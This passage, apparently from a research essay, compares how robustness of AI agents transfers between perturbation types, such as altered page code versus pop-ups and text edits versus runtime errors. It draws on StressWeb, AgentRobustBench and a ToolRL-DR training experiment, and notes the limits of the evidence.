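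The size of the losses did not carry over from altered page code to pop-ups. The models lost an average of 7.5% of their clean score with altered page code and 20% with pop-ups. A tester couldn't estimate the pop-up losses by multiplying every page-code loss by the same factor, because the pop-up loss was 1.9 times the page-code loss for GLM-4.6V and 3.6 times for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Twenty-one models under runtime errors

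Zhou and colleagues published results for more models, although the runtime errors in their AgentRobustBench are stand-ins for field conditions. From these results, we can calculate two retention ratios for each of the 21 models, one for the three categories of text edits combined and one for the six error messages. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two ratios is 0.38. A correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in 11, and the models are not fully independent cases because several share a base model.

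Some models' ranks changed a lot with the type of perturbation. Qwen3-32B ranked second under text edits but 16th under runtime errors, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ranked 18th under text edits and fourth under runtime errors. The sharpest contrast is between two models made from the same small base model, one trained to use tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and the other through supervised training on example answers.

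| Training method | Clean accuracy | Retention, text edits | Retention, runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Supervised training | 59.8% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The supervised model solved only about 2% of tasks after a runtime error. A developer who tested only text edits would have missed this weakness, because the two models seemed about equally robust to those edits.

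The answer also depends on whether a buyer cares about the share of accuracy an agent keeps or about how many tasks it completes. In StressWeb, the models' scores with altered page code ranked them in almost the same order as their scores with pop-ups (0.95). But their clean scores predicted that order nearly as well (0.90), so the perturbation test added little. In AgentRobustBench, accuracy under text edits correlated at 0.56 with accuracy under runtime errors, compared with 0.37 for clean accuracy. The text edits therefore gave useful extra information about which models would complete more tasks, even though the retention ratios agreed only weakly.

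### Training on edits and testing on errors

Robustness can also carry over if training on scripted edits makes an agent better at handling other problems. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a training method, ToolRL-DR. They took an existing reinforcement learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced its 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, drawn from their 16 types of text edit.

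They left runtime errors out of the training, partly because including them would have required a custom environment. This also made the experiment a test of transfer, because any improvement on runtime errors would have to come from training on the text edits. The group expected no improvement.

| | Trained on clean examples | Trained on edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
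| Accuracy after runtime errors | 32.3% | 41.2% |
| Gap in points | 31.5 | 23.1 |

share of the gap closed = (31.5 − 23.1) ÷ 31.5 ≈ 0.27

In 1,194 tests with runtime errors, failures fell from 808 to 702. Failures in which the model gave up without making another call dropped from 380 to about 240, while those in which it made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more persistent.

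This is the best evidence among these agent studies that work on easy perturbations can help with harder ones, but it comes from one small model. Each runtime error was also a single message, and the scoring rewarded an immediate retry even after a rate limit or a refused login, where retrying can do harm. The same training could therefore make an agent worse at handling the conditions these messages represent.

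Robustness transferred only partly, even between kinds of text edit. The group trained a model on typos, rephrasings and distracting extra tools, then tested it on misleading tool names and descriptions. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, but it reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading names and descriptions.

Successful training on easy perturbations also doesn't show that they make a valid test. Training on edited examples may improve every model, while scores on those edits still fail to predict which of two models will handle an outage better.

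### Failures in deployment

None of these agent studies compares perturbation scores with failures in deployment. Zhou and colleagues used bug reports to help choose their perturbations, but they didn't check whether agents that score badly on them also fail more often in use. Just and colleagues compared mutants with bugs that developers had fixed, whereas the agent comparisons above compare one simulation with another. Even a strong correlation between scores on altered page code and scores on StressWeb's pop-ups would not show that those pop-ups predict how an agent handles the ones on real websites.
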